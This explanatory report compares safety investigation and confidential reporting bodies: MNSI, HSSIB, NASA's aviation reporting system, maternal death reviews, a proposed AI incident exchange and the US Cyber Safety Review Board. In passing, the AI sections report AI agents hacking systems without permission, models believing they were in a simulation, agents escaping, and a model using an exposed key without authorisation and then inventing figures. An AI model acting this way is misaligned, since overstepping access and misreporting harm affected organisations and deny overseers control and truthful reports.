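With the family's consent, MNSI books a first clinical review, in which advisers with long experience of maternity care help the investigators understand what happened. The investigators also check for barriers that may have affected the mother's care, such as language or deprivation. They interview the parents and the staff, and nearly always meet staff online. MNSI used interpreters and translators 460 times in the year, in 34 languages.

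The investigators look for problems in how the maternity unit works. For example, a midwife may have misread the baby's heart rate during labour because the unit was using two conflicting sets of guidance. MNSI found similar confusion at one trust, where staff were using the 2017 and 2022 national guidelines and a third method.

If an internal panel agrees that a concern is urgent, MNSI writes to the trust without waiting for the final report, and the trust has five working days to describe its immediate actions. MNSI sent 21 such letters in 2024/25. One concerned a trust whose telephone system passed unanswered calls from pregnant women to the labour ward, which could delay urgent calls and interrupt staff caring for women in labour. The trust changed how it handled calls, and other trusts in the region began working on shared guidance.

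A panel reviews the draft report. The trust and the parents check it for factual errors and later receive the final version. The report may contain recommendations, which the trust is responsible for carrying out. It may also contain "safety prompts", which are questions for the trust to consider when the investigators lack the evidence for a recommendation or the issue lies outside the case.

MNSI doesn't publish the reports, to protect families' confidentiality. It publishes the recommendations once a year, a step it brought forward after a freedom of information request. Outsiders can therefore see what investigators told a trust to change, but not the full account of what went wrong.

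### Keeping up with the cases

According to MNSI, trusts had made 6,018 referrals by March 2024, from which the programme had opened 3,856 investigations and completed 3,505. Over its first six years, it opened an average of about 640 investigations a year and completed about 580. In 2024/25 it opened 618 and completed 613.

Ministers' directions give MNSI six months from the referral to finish an investigation "where reasonably practicable". It usually takes longer. For cases referred between October 2023 and September 2024, MNSI reported these results:

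| Time since referral | All 619 investigations | The 374 without external delays |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within six months | 40% | 57% |
| Between six and seven months | 32% | 30% |
| More than seven months | 28% | 13% |

The last two rows include a few investigations that were still open at the end of March 2025. External delays include waiting for a post-mortem report, a police investigation, medical records or a family's consent. More staff would not shorten most of these delays, but external delays don't explain all the lateness, because 43% of the cases without one also missed the target.

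The backlog was nevertheless small. At the end of March 2025, 49 unfinished investigations had taken more than six months, which is fewer than the number completed in a month, and none had been active for more than a year. By comparison, the NTSB's investigations took an average of 22 months in 2020, though its investigators often have to recover and test wreckage.

Several changes have probably helped MNSI keep the backlog down. Qualifying referrals have fallen by 25% since 2021/22, although the number of investigations MNSI opened rose by 7% in 2024/25. It shortened its reports in April 2024 to focus on the causes of the harm. When monthly figures showed that late consent was delaying cases, it began booking the first clinical review automatically as soon as consent arrived.

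MNSI also trained 28 investigators during the year. Recruits spend three weeks on a largely residential course, which includes practice interviews, and then must demonstrate competence in ten areas. This is much quicker than training someone to examine an aircraft engine, and clinical advisers provide much of the specialist knowledge.

The following year was similar. MNSI completed 618 investigations in 2025/26 and made more than 1,300 recommendations, according to *MNSI Annual Report and Recommendations 2025/26* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026).

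### What each programme produces

MNSI's 613 investigations in 2024/25 led to 1,122 recommendations to 126 organisations, or about nine per organisation. By contrast, about one in 200 NTSB aviation reports led to a recommendation. MNSI usually tells one trust to fix a problem in its own unit, whereas the NTSB tends to save recommendations for problems that a regulator or manufacturer could fix across an industry.

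HSSIB's output is closer to the NTSB's recommendations than to MNSI's. It can choose a risk that affects many hospitals, investigate it across organisations, enter premises, demand documents and address recommendations to the national bodies that could reduce it. In 2025, for example, it published a review of maternity and neonatal services as a whole. It also trains NHS staff to investigate incidents, and helped design the tool that MNSI uses to audit its own reports. The number of reports would therefore be a poor measure of HSSIB's selective programme.

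The maternity programme can also find national problems because it has many cases to compare. MNSI reviewed 109 investigations involving remote hospitals and found that staff shortages, limited specialist services, bad weather and ferry timetables complicated emergency care. In other cases, mothers with sickle cell trait had blood tests for diabetes that are unreliable for people with the trait. Laboratories correctly declined to process the samples, but nobody then assessed the mothers' risk of diabetes another way. A trust that saw only one such case might have treated it as a clerical oversight.

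A single case can also lead to national action. After an MNSI investigation, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator issued new safety information on blood transfusion sets, according to MNSI's *Latest news*.

Still, MNSI's director, Sandy Lewis, wrote in the 2024/25 report that sharing these wider lessons in a way that changes care remained a challenge. Investigating every case gives MNSI evidence that a selective body would lack, but MNSI also has to analyse that evidence and persuade hospitals to act on it while finishing about 50 investigations a month.

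### Repeated findings and uncertain results

Clinical assessment, guidance, communication and escalation (calling in more senior or specialist help) were among the five most frequent themes in MNSI's recommendations in both 2024/25 and 2025/26. These categories are broad, so two recommendations about "communication" may have little in common. Still, the overlap suggests that MNSI seldom finds a new kind of failure in its 600th investigation of the year.

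Baroness Valerie Amos reached a similar conclusion about maternity care as a whole in the National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), writing that the problems she had identified "are not new". According to Mondaq's *Amos Report*, her team found 895 recommendations on maternity care made between 2014 and 2025, many of them overlapping. MNSI made more than that in 2024/25 alone, so the total can't include all its recommendations to individual trusts.

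Amos called the system of investigations "almost impenetrable" and found no robust arrangements for putting their findings into routine practice. MNSI's *Responding the Care Quality Commission State of Care Report 2025* describes the gap between raising concerns and seeing change as a key safety risk. More investigations will do little to make births safer if trusts are not acting on the recommendations they already have.

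But Amos heard families accuse trusts' internal investigators of "marking their own homework". She recommended that families have the right to ask a trust to commission an independent investigation. The trust would still choose the investigator, so the investigation might not be fully independent.

Families can benefit from an individual investigation even if it repeats a familiar finding. One told MNSI that the most helpful part had been getting "some answers as to what actually happened". A selective programme can't give those answers to parents whose case it doesn't choose. MNSI has little survey evidence on families, however. In 2024/25 only 25 families let it use their feedback, and 22 of them agreed that its contact with them had made them feel part of the investigation. MNSI acknowledges that 25 is a low number, and the families who gave permission may have been more satisfied than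 the rest.

Trusts' staff were also positive. Of the 210 who answered a survey, 86% thought that MNSI's investigations were improving safety and culture at their trust and across the NHS. The survey suggests goodwill towards MNSI, but it can't show that fewer mothers or babies came to harm.

In 2015 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, pledged to halve the rates of stillbirth, neonatal death and maternal death by 2030. Harris writes in *Will The Amos Report Or The Ockenden Report Have More Impact* that England will miss that target, that stillbirths remain above their pre-pandemic level, and that maternal deaths are at a 20-year high. However, MNSI reported in 2026 that recorded cases of brain dysfunction in newborns from a lack of oxygen had fallen.

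We can't infer much about the programme's effect from either trend. Reported brain injuries could fall because of better care, fewer births or changes in diagnosis, and maternal deaths could rise for reasons that investigators can't influence. MNSI also covers every trust, so researchers have no English hospitals without it to use as a comparison. They could have tested its effect much better if some trusts had joined years after others.

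### The safe space

The Health and Care Act 2022 forbids the unauthorised disclosure of protected material that HSSIB obtains in its investigations, such as what a nurse tells an investigator.

HSSIB may still disclose material for some purposes, such as addressing a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone who wants it for other purposes can apply to the High Court, which can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm it would do to investigations, including by making future witnesses less willing to talk.

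Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, don't get routine access to safe space material. The Medical Defence Union, which represents doctors in legal disputes, says both houses of Parliament agreed to this after a campaign by the union. The health service ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about the NHS, supported the creation of HSSIB but feared that the safe space would hinder its own work. PHSO's *Briefing for Peers on the Health and Care Bill* endorsed an amendment to give the ombudsman access. These objections have some force, because a bereaved family may need a coroner or the ombudsman to establish facts that staff have already told HSSIB in confidence.

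The statutory protection covers HSSIB but not MNSI. Parents who receive an MNSI report can show it to a lawyer, and maternity claims cost the NHS more than £2 billion a year. MNSI also sends the CQC a copy of every letter of concern, so a midwife who mentions a dangerous practice in an interview might help alert the regulator to it.

In MNSI's survey, 91% of staff felt comfortable speaking openly and thought the questions were about learning rather than blame. This is some evidence that investigators can earn people's trust without a statutory safe space, but the survey missed anyone too worried to answer it. Amos found that many staff in maternity services feared blame when things went wrong.

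### The plan to merge HSSIB into the regulator

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Dr Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the CQC. The review found that patient safety investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. The government agreed to the merger and put it in its Health Bill. It argued in a fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), that providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator. The CQC would keep the safe space behind what the Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) calls an "internal wall".

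The same bill would give the CQC five years instead of three to prosecute providers for unsafe care. A nurse would have had to trust one part of an organisation to keep her account from another part that might be preparing a prosecution.

The CQC itself was worried about a conflict of interest. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), it described a case in which its regulatory arm might ask a court to admit an investigation report as evidence while its investigators argued against admitting it. Its board would also be accountable for information that it could not see or act on. In evidence quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, the CQC said it had not yet determined whether any workable arrangement could completely resolve the conflict.

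Patient safety managers feared that staff would stop trusting the safe space, even if the law kept it intact. In a Commons debate in July, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* (2026), one speaker argued that Dash had not made the case for abolishing a body less than three years old.

The government dropped the merger in October 2026, while the House of Lords was considering the bill, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). HSSIB will keep its separate legal status. MNSI remains inside the CQC, and the government has confirmed that the programme will continue until at least 2030, according to Healthcare Management's *Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations programme to continue to 2030*.

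## Confidential review bodies in aviation, health care and AI

A confidential review body collects accounts or records of what went wrong, removes the names, and publishes lessons that outsiders shouldn't be able to trace to anyone. MNSI's investigators, by contrast, know which hospital they are writing about, and the family gets a report that a lawyer can read. A confidential review body mostly gives up holding people to account in the hope that they will be candid. It also works largely on paper, so it can review far more cases than a body that sends investigators to the scene.

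The designers of such a body have to decide who holds the data, who reviews it, when the names come off, what a court can obtain, what reporters get in return and what the public sees. Three working systems have made different choices:

| | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | UK confidential enquiry into maternal deaths | US state maternal mortality review committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | A research agency with no power over pilots | A research group led by a university | Usually the state health department |
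| Who reviews it | Analysts who have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics | Clinicians from around the UK | A panel of clinicians, public health staff and community members |
| When the names come off | After analysis, in case an analyst needs to phone the reporter | Before the reviewers see the records | Before the committee discusses the case |
| Main protection from the courts | NASA destroys the original report | Reviewers work from anonymised records | State law shields the committee's files and discussions |
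| What reporters get | A waiver of some penalties | No immunity | No immunity |
| What the public sees | A database of anonymised reports, and a newsletter | A national report every year | Combined findings, often years later |

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The NTSB discovered that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA (2026), that airline had told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

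The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots, they had reason not to report their own mistakes to it. The FAA asked NASA, which has no enforcement role in aviation, to design and run a replacement, which opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for it. A neutral host can apparently take money from an interested party, as long as that party never sees the names of the people who report.

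#### What happens to a report

Reports come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, categorise it and decide how much more work it needs. If several people have described the same event, staff combine their accounts. NASA can't remove the reporter's name as soon as a report arrives, because an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.

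The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter and deletes those details from its own files. It then destroys the paper and electronic copies of the original report. If the report went through full analysis, NASA adds a coded version without names to the public database.

Removing reporters' names protects them more reliably than many legal safeguards do, because a court can't order NASA to hand over a name it no longer has. The drawback is that nobody can ask the reporter further questions once the name is gone.

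#### What immunity a pilot gets

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting that he had briefly flown through a corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he thought he had permission to enter.

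The FAA will not fine a pilot like Accascina or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions, which NASA quotes from the FAA's advisory circular:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation in any enforcement action over the previous five years;
- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

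He can use the returned strip as proof to claim the immunity, so NASA doesn't have to keep a list of people who have admitted to breaking the rules.

The immunity is limited. The FAA may still make a finding of violation, which would presumably stop him from using the waiver again for five years. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so it doesn't protect him from a lawsuit or from his employer. If he reports an accident or a crime, he also loses confidentiality. Under the same circular, NASA refers accident reports to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice, with the reporter's name still attached.

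#### How many reports the analysts can handle

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. Analysts screen every report but fully analyze only some, and the share they fully analyze has fallen substantially.

Data behind a chart in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2019) show that the share of events given a full record began to fall between fiscal 1981 and fiscal 1993. In fiscal 1981 NASA received 4,446 reports and made a full record of each of the 3,245 separate events. In fiscal 1993 it received 30,498 reports and made 6,779 full records, which covered 28% of the events, and the rest got an abbreviated record.

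Analysts apparently chose about 13% of the 219,092 reports received from 2008 to 2011 for the full public database (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations*). That is roughly 7,100 a year, almost the same as in 1993, although the yearly intake had nearly doubled. A likely reason appears in an undated InvestigateWest article, which describes a team of about ten part-time experts whose funding had not risen since 1997. The article says 20% of reports were processed fully.

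The number of full analyses therefore seems to depend on the number of analysts. If analysts still fully analysed about 7,000 reports in 2023, that was only one in 15. This is less alarming than it would be for a body that investigates accidents, because many reports describe familiar slips, and up to 1993 about a fifth or more of each year's reports described an event that someone else had also reported. But NASA promises reporters only that someone will read what they send.

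#### What comes out

When a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but it can't order them to act. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts. The fixes are often small. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on the tarmac that was hard to see in bad weather. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a discrepancy between two charts about the direction of a holding pattern.

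NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Each report is one person's account of an event, and some reporters have a licence to protect. The reports can suggest where to look for a cause, but someone else has to establish it. The number of reports does not show how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

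### Maternal death reviews

A confidential body can also review every serious case of one kind, if there are few enough of them.

Doctors in England and Wales have reviewed maternal deaths in confidence since 1952, and the enquiry now covers the whole UK. MBRRACE-UK, a research collaboration led from the University of Oxford, runs it. When a woman dies during pregnancy or within a year of its end, her hospital notifies the researchers and sends them her medical records. Staff remove anything that identifies the woman, the people who treated her or the hospital. Specialists establish the cause of death. Ten to fifteen reviewers, from fields such as midwifery, obstetrics and anaesthesia, then assess her care and consider whether better care might have saved her.

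MNSI investigates some of the same deaths in England, but its investigators talk to the staff and the family, while the enquiry's reviewers rely on documents. If a midwife phoned for a doctor who never came, and nobody wrote down the call, the reviewers may not find out.

From 2020 to 2022, 275 women in the UK died during pregnancy or within six weeks of its end from causes linked to the pregnancy. With about 92 deaths a year and ten to fifteen reviewers for each, the enquiry needs roughly 900 to 1,400 individual assessments a year. It can manage this because the deaths are rare and clinicians give their time. The process is still slow, and the report on those deaths came out in October 2024, more than four and a half years after the earliest of them.

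The best evidence that the reviews save lives concerns blood clots. Successive reports had identified clots as a leading cause of maternal death and called for better prevention, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists issued a national guideline in 2004. Deaths from clots then fell from 41 in 2003–05 to 18 in 2006–08. The timing suggests that the guideline helped, though other changes in care may have contributed. The gain has not lasted, and clots were again the leading cause of maternal death in 2020–22.

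#### State committees in the United States

Nearly every US state has a maternal mortality review committee, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, helps fund most of them. The committees review deaths up to a year after pregnancy. Staff gather medical records and other documents and write a summary without names. The committee then decides whether the death was related to the pregnancy, what caused it, whether it was preventable, what contributed to it, and what changes would help and by how much. Besides obstetricians and midwives, a committee may include a forensic pathologist, a social worker and people from the communities where most of the deaths occur.

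State laws generally protect the committee's files and discussions from subpoena and keep them out of civil trials. A family's lawyer can still obtain the original medical records from the hospital. The protection therefore covers the experts' opinions of the care but not the evidence of what happened, much like the protection for NTSB reports.

The committees' combined findings are valuable. In September 2022 the CDC published results from 36 states on 1,018 pregnancy-related deaths between 2017 and 2019, more than 80% of which the committees had judged preventable. But by then more than two and a half years had passed since the most recent of those deaths.

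Delays can also lead a committee to skip cases. In 2024 the Texas committee decided not to review deaths from 2022 and 2023 so that it could move on to more recent ones. But those were the first full years after the state banned nearly all abortions, when outsiders most wanted to know whether the ban had led to deaths.

Georgia dismissed its entire committee in November 2024 after trying and failing to find out who had disclosed its confidential reviews of individual deaths. In September the news organisation ProPublica had reported that the committee judged the deaths of two women, Amber Thurman and Candi Miller, to be preventable. Both had died in 2022 after Georgia's abortion restrictions took effect.

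### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

AI companies have no equivalent of either system, but some have proposed one. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The chipmaker Nvidia had launched the alliance a week earlier. It already had more than 120 member organisations, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the draft.

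The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, proposes a shared review body for AI security incidents in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Companies now investigate these incidents internally, and what they learn tends to stay there. The same failure to share lessons contributed to the fatal crash of TWA 514. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, look for safeguards that keep failing, and turn the results into guidance and tests that anyone could use. The foundation names NASA's system as a model.

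#### What members would have to do

Members would report any incident in which an AI system broke into someone else's system, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
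|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Under the draft, the model's intent would not affect the duty to report an incident. A model's belief that its environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it", so the rule would cover the hacking incidents at Anthropic, where the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation.

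Members would also have to preserve prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials, approval records, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a complete timeline, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). The review would also examine whether a cloud provider or other partner had undermined a safeguard that the developer was relying on. METR and Redwood would have found such a file very useful, and its approval records might have shown who let OpenAI's evaluations restart in July.

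The public report makes SAFE quite different from NASA's system, which never asks pilots to publish anything. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an AI agent, which records everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that experts with access to it could work out better controls. In aviation, the NTSB reads flight recorders, while NASA's analysts rely on voluntary reports. SAFE would combine the NTSB's kind of evidence with NASA's confidentiality, but would lack the NTSB's power to demand information.

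#### Who would run it

The draft recommends that SAFE operate neutrally, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Membership would be open to AI developers, their customers, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

Accascina objects that this leaves out what made pilots trust NASA's system, a public host with no commercial interest. He points out that SAFE would help decide what counts as an AI incident and how it is investigated, and argues that an industry group should not do this alone. He would give public bodies such as the OECD a say in the categories and in how lessons are shared, but no veto and no access to confidential reports.

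An earlier American proposal, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), suggested a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at NIST, a public agency with no enforcement role. It estimated the cost at $10–25 million a year. People reporting incidents could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and employees would be protected from retaliation. But the staff might also share incidents with the Department of Justice, while taking steps to limit retribution against those who had come forward. That possibility would probably concern companies' lawyers. NASA's promise is much simpler, because it rules out giving enforcers any information except about accidents and crimes.

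#### No legal protection

SAFE has no formal safe harbour, according to Axios, so a company that reported an incident would get no immunity in return. The alliance could not grant immunity itself, because only a legislature can stop a court from ordering a company to produce documents, and only an enforcement agency can promise not to use its own powers. Members would be preparing a detailed file on their own failure that California's attorney general could ask for.

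Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance expects the habit of sharing information about cyberthreats to carry over. That may be harder than it expects, because a SAFE report would often describe what a company's own product did to someone else, while a security team sharing details of an attack is usually describing a crime against its company.

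A legislature that wanted to copy the pilots' immunity would have to decide who should get it. The FAA's waiver protects an individual who made an honest mistake and might otherwise lose a licence. In AI the reporter would be a company, possibly one worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept the same immunity for AI providers after a summer in which agents escaped. As a compromise, a legislature could protect the engineers who report and leave the company liable.

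#### What has happened since

On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over governance of the whole alliance, so Nvidia no longer hosts the project it started. At that time, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that the software company had joined the alliance, but didn't mention SAFE.

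The more serious gap is in the membership. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft came out, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The two companies behind the incidents that prompted SAFE would therefore have had no duty to report those incidents to the alliance.

### What confidentiality hides and what it brings out

Critics of confidential review say it hides failures from the public and from the people harmed. Georgia's committee concluded that two deaths were preventable, and the public learned this only because someone broke the rules. The UK enquiry's national report doesn't tell a widower whether better care would have saved his wife. A passenger can search NASA's database for reports of exhausted crews but can't find out which airline they worked for.

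The usual reply is that without confidentiality people would stop talking, and there would be no information to disclose. The best evidence for this comes from air traffic controllers. They could report to NASA from 1976, but their direct reports never exceeded 1,689 a year between 2001 and 2011. The FAA then introduced a separate confidential programme under an agreement with the controllers' union, in which local committees investigate and resolve the reports. In 2010, the programme's first full year of sending copies to NASA, controllers filed 8,474 reports, about five times the peak for direct reports. Officials at NASA's reporting system told Rosenkrans that the reports had also become more candid and detailed.

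This shows that the design of a reporting system can greatly change how much people say. It is weaker evidence for confidentiality itself, since NASA had offered that all along. The changes were that the union had agreed to the rules and that someone would act on each report.

Some people also talk without legal protection, as MNSI's staff survey suggested. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models under its own name, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model used an exposed access key without authorisation, then made up the figures it still couldn't find. OpenAI said it would now publish such cases before it had fully fixed them. But the company chose the six cases and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they are weak evidence of what it would volunteer when the news was worse.

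Fear of liability may not be the main reason companies stay silent. OpenAI said it delayed notifying Services Australia for 84 days because it wanted to understand the facts first. A firm deadline might have led it to give notice sooner, but it is not clear that a safe harbour would have.

Much of the dispute would be resolved if victims, investigators and the public received different information. SAFE's draft would sensibly require a company to notify the organisations its system had harmed, regardless of what it told the exchange in confidence. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that expire and are open to review. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not alone decide what is safe to publish.

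Reports will be harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A description of what an agent did, on what scale and to whom, may identify the developer to anyone who follows the news. A confidential reporting system for AI could probably protect the engineer who reported a problem, but it would often fail to conceal the company, so it would have to rely more on legal limits on how others can use the report.

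Another question is which incidents a confidential system should accept. NASA's system accepts near misses and small violations, and sends accidents to the NTSB, which publishes its findings. Maternal death reviews cover the most serious outcomes, but in the UK a coroner or MNSI can examine the same death and give the family an explanation. SAFE would handle both near misses and serious breaches confidentially, with no public investigator to take over the serious ones. Senator Markey's bill would provide for both a near-miss reporting system and a federal board that investigates incidents.

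## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the bill for an AI investigation board

In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, which would investigate how serious cyberattacks had succeeded and recommend changes. The board operated for less than three years and published three reports before the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. Senator Markey's bill would create a new board with stronger powers to investigate attacks by AI agents, and the old board's record shows which of those powers matter.

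### How the board worked

The order placed the board inside the Department of Homeland Security, which gave it a small staff. The department set it up in February 2022, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. Its charter provided for 20 standing members and allowed others to join particular reviews, as a group of senators noted in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2025).

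In January 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board had 15 members. Some represented federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, the NSA and the FBI. The director of CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, appointed the rest from the private sector. They included executives from Google and from Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, according to The Washington Times (2024).

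The NTSB inspired the cyber board, but the two had little in common beyond the idea. Like the cyber board's members, the NTSB's five members leave most of the investigating to other people, but they have about 400 employees to do it. The cyber board's members all had full-time jobs elsewhere and fit reviews around them. They could not subpoena anyone, so they depended on companies to volunteer documents and interviews. In practice, they and the department had wide discretion over which incidents to review.

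### What it reviewed and what it left out

| Subject | Time taken | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a flaw in widely used free software | About 5 months, to July 2022 | Vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer |
| Lapsus$, a group of hackers who extorted companies | About 8 months, to August 2023 | The hackers beat well-defended companies with cheap, familiar tricks |
| The 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service | About 8 months, to April 2024 | The breach was preventable, and Microsoft's security culture was inadequate |
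| Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telephone companies | Unfinished in January 2025 | None published |

Developers had built Log4j, a component that records what a program is doing, into a vast number of products. Attackers could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. Lapsus$ exploited people more than software flaws. For example, its members, some of them teenagers, would persuade a phone company to transfer an employee's number to them, then receive the employee's login codes.

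The Microsoft review was the toughest of the three. Hackers linked to China had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm the identity of people logging in, and had used it to read the email of senior US officials. Although Microsoft cooperated, the board blamed it for a series of avoidable errors, and nobody established how the hackers had got the key.

Biden's order had told the board to review the SolarWinds hack first, but the board started with Log4j and never reviewed SolarWinds. Investigators had discovered in December 2020 that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds's network software and used it to enter several federal agencies. John Miller, a lawyer for the technology industry, told senators in 2024 that the hack had been an attack on identity systems, which check who is logging in, as well as on the software supply chain. The hackers who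 later breached Microsoft also exploited an identity system. A review of SolarWinds might have drawn attention to that weakness earlier, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the Microsoft breach.

The board was fast by the standards of accident investigation. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) notes that inquiries into plane crashes and oil spills can take years. But the board's members mostly read and discussed what others had already found, which is quicker than investigating from scratch.

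### The January 2024 hearing

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board on 17 January 2024, after the board's first two reports and before its report on Microsoft. The transcript, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), records the testimony of three witnesses. Miller represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of 80 large companies. Tarah Wheeler ran a small cybersecurity company, and Trey Herr directed a cyber policy programme at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. All three supported having such a board but disagreed about how to build it.

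#### Conflicts of interest

Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked like the cyber board, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive would investigate plane crashes. She wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators. Until then, she said, members should at least withdraw from any review of a competitor.

Miller's own association was divided. Some companies thought the board needed people from security firms because those firms see so much of what attackers do. Others feared that the few companies with seats would gain an advantage over the rest. The board was reviewing breaches of Microsoft's services at the time, so a Google executive's seat might understandably have worried a competitor.

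Herr replied that government and industry are both compromised, because someone in them designed, certified, sold or bought the system that failed. He said a board whose members had no possible conflict of interest would know so little about these systems that its work would be "nearly meaningless". He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside.

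As Herr rightly says, the people who understand a system usually have a stake in it. The cyber board gave such experts a vote, but the NTSB's party system gets their help without making them board members.

#### Subpoenas

The department had asked Congress to give the board subpoena power. Wheeler, who had worked on responses to cyberattacks, recalled a lawyer telling her to shut up while she was trying to stop data from leaking. She thought the real answers usually lay "about three layers deeper" than anything companies were telling the board. But she opposed giving subpoena power to the board as it stood, because an industry member could use it against a competitor and an official could use it to regulate. She would give it only to an independent agency.

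Miller considered the request premature. A 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to CISA, but CISA was still writing the detailed rules, so nobody knew yet what information the government would get without subpoenas. He also worried that subpoenas would damage CISA's long partnership with industry. For companies to talk, he said, the law should keep what they told the board out of lawsuits, enforcement actions and public records requests.

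Herr didn't think reports could replace an investigation. He compared the reports required by the 2022 law to the labels on a file's tabs, and the board's work to the papers inside. He added that the NTSB's subpoenas are less threatening than a prosecutor's because they serve an inquiry that can't punish anyone.

#### The choice of cases and the quality of the reports

Miller's members regarded Log4j as an obvious choice but were less sure about Lapsus$. The Lapsus$ review covered a group of attackers, extended beyond it to similar groups, and largely repeated recommendations that others had already made. Miller asked for clear, published criteria for choosing what to review. Herr agreed that the board should study specific failures and leave criminal groups to others.

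Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire counted at least 14 other government bodies that reviewed cyber incidents and asked what this board added. Herr answered that it looked for root causes without assigning fault, chose and investigated cases independently, and could return to old incidents whose importance had become clear only later. The last two claims were weak in practice, because the department could remove members at will and the board had not reviewed SolarWinds, the obvious old incident to return to.

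Wheeler's harshest criticism was of the reports themselves. She summarised their advice as "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", which everyone in her field already knew. She said the reports didn't trace an incident back step by step to show where each process had failed, and compared this to explaining a plane crash by saying that the pilot had flown into the ground. Her complaint was fair for the first two reports but less so for the third, which examined Microsoft's decisions in detail and identified the company as responsible for them.

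Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how to make anyone follow the board's recommendations. Herr said this would be harder than in aviation, where most advice naturally goes to the FAA, because a cyber report might concern thousands of companies. He suggested that Congress pick the two or three most important agencies and require them to consider and answer the board's findings. At least one agency had already acted voluntarily. After the Lapsus$ report, the Federal Communications Commission warned mobile operators about fraudulent phone number transfers, citing the board's work.

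### The department's proposal

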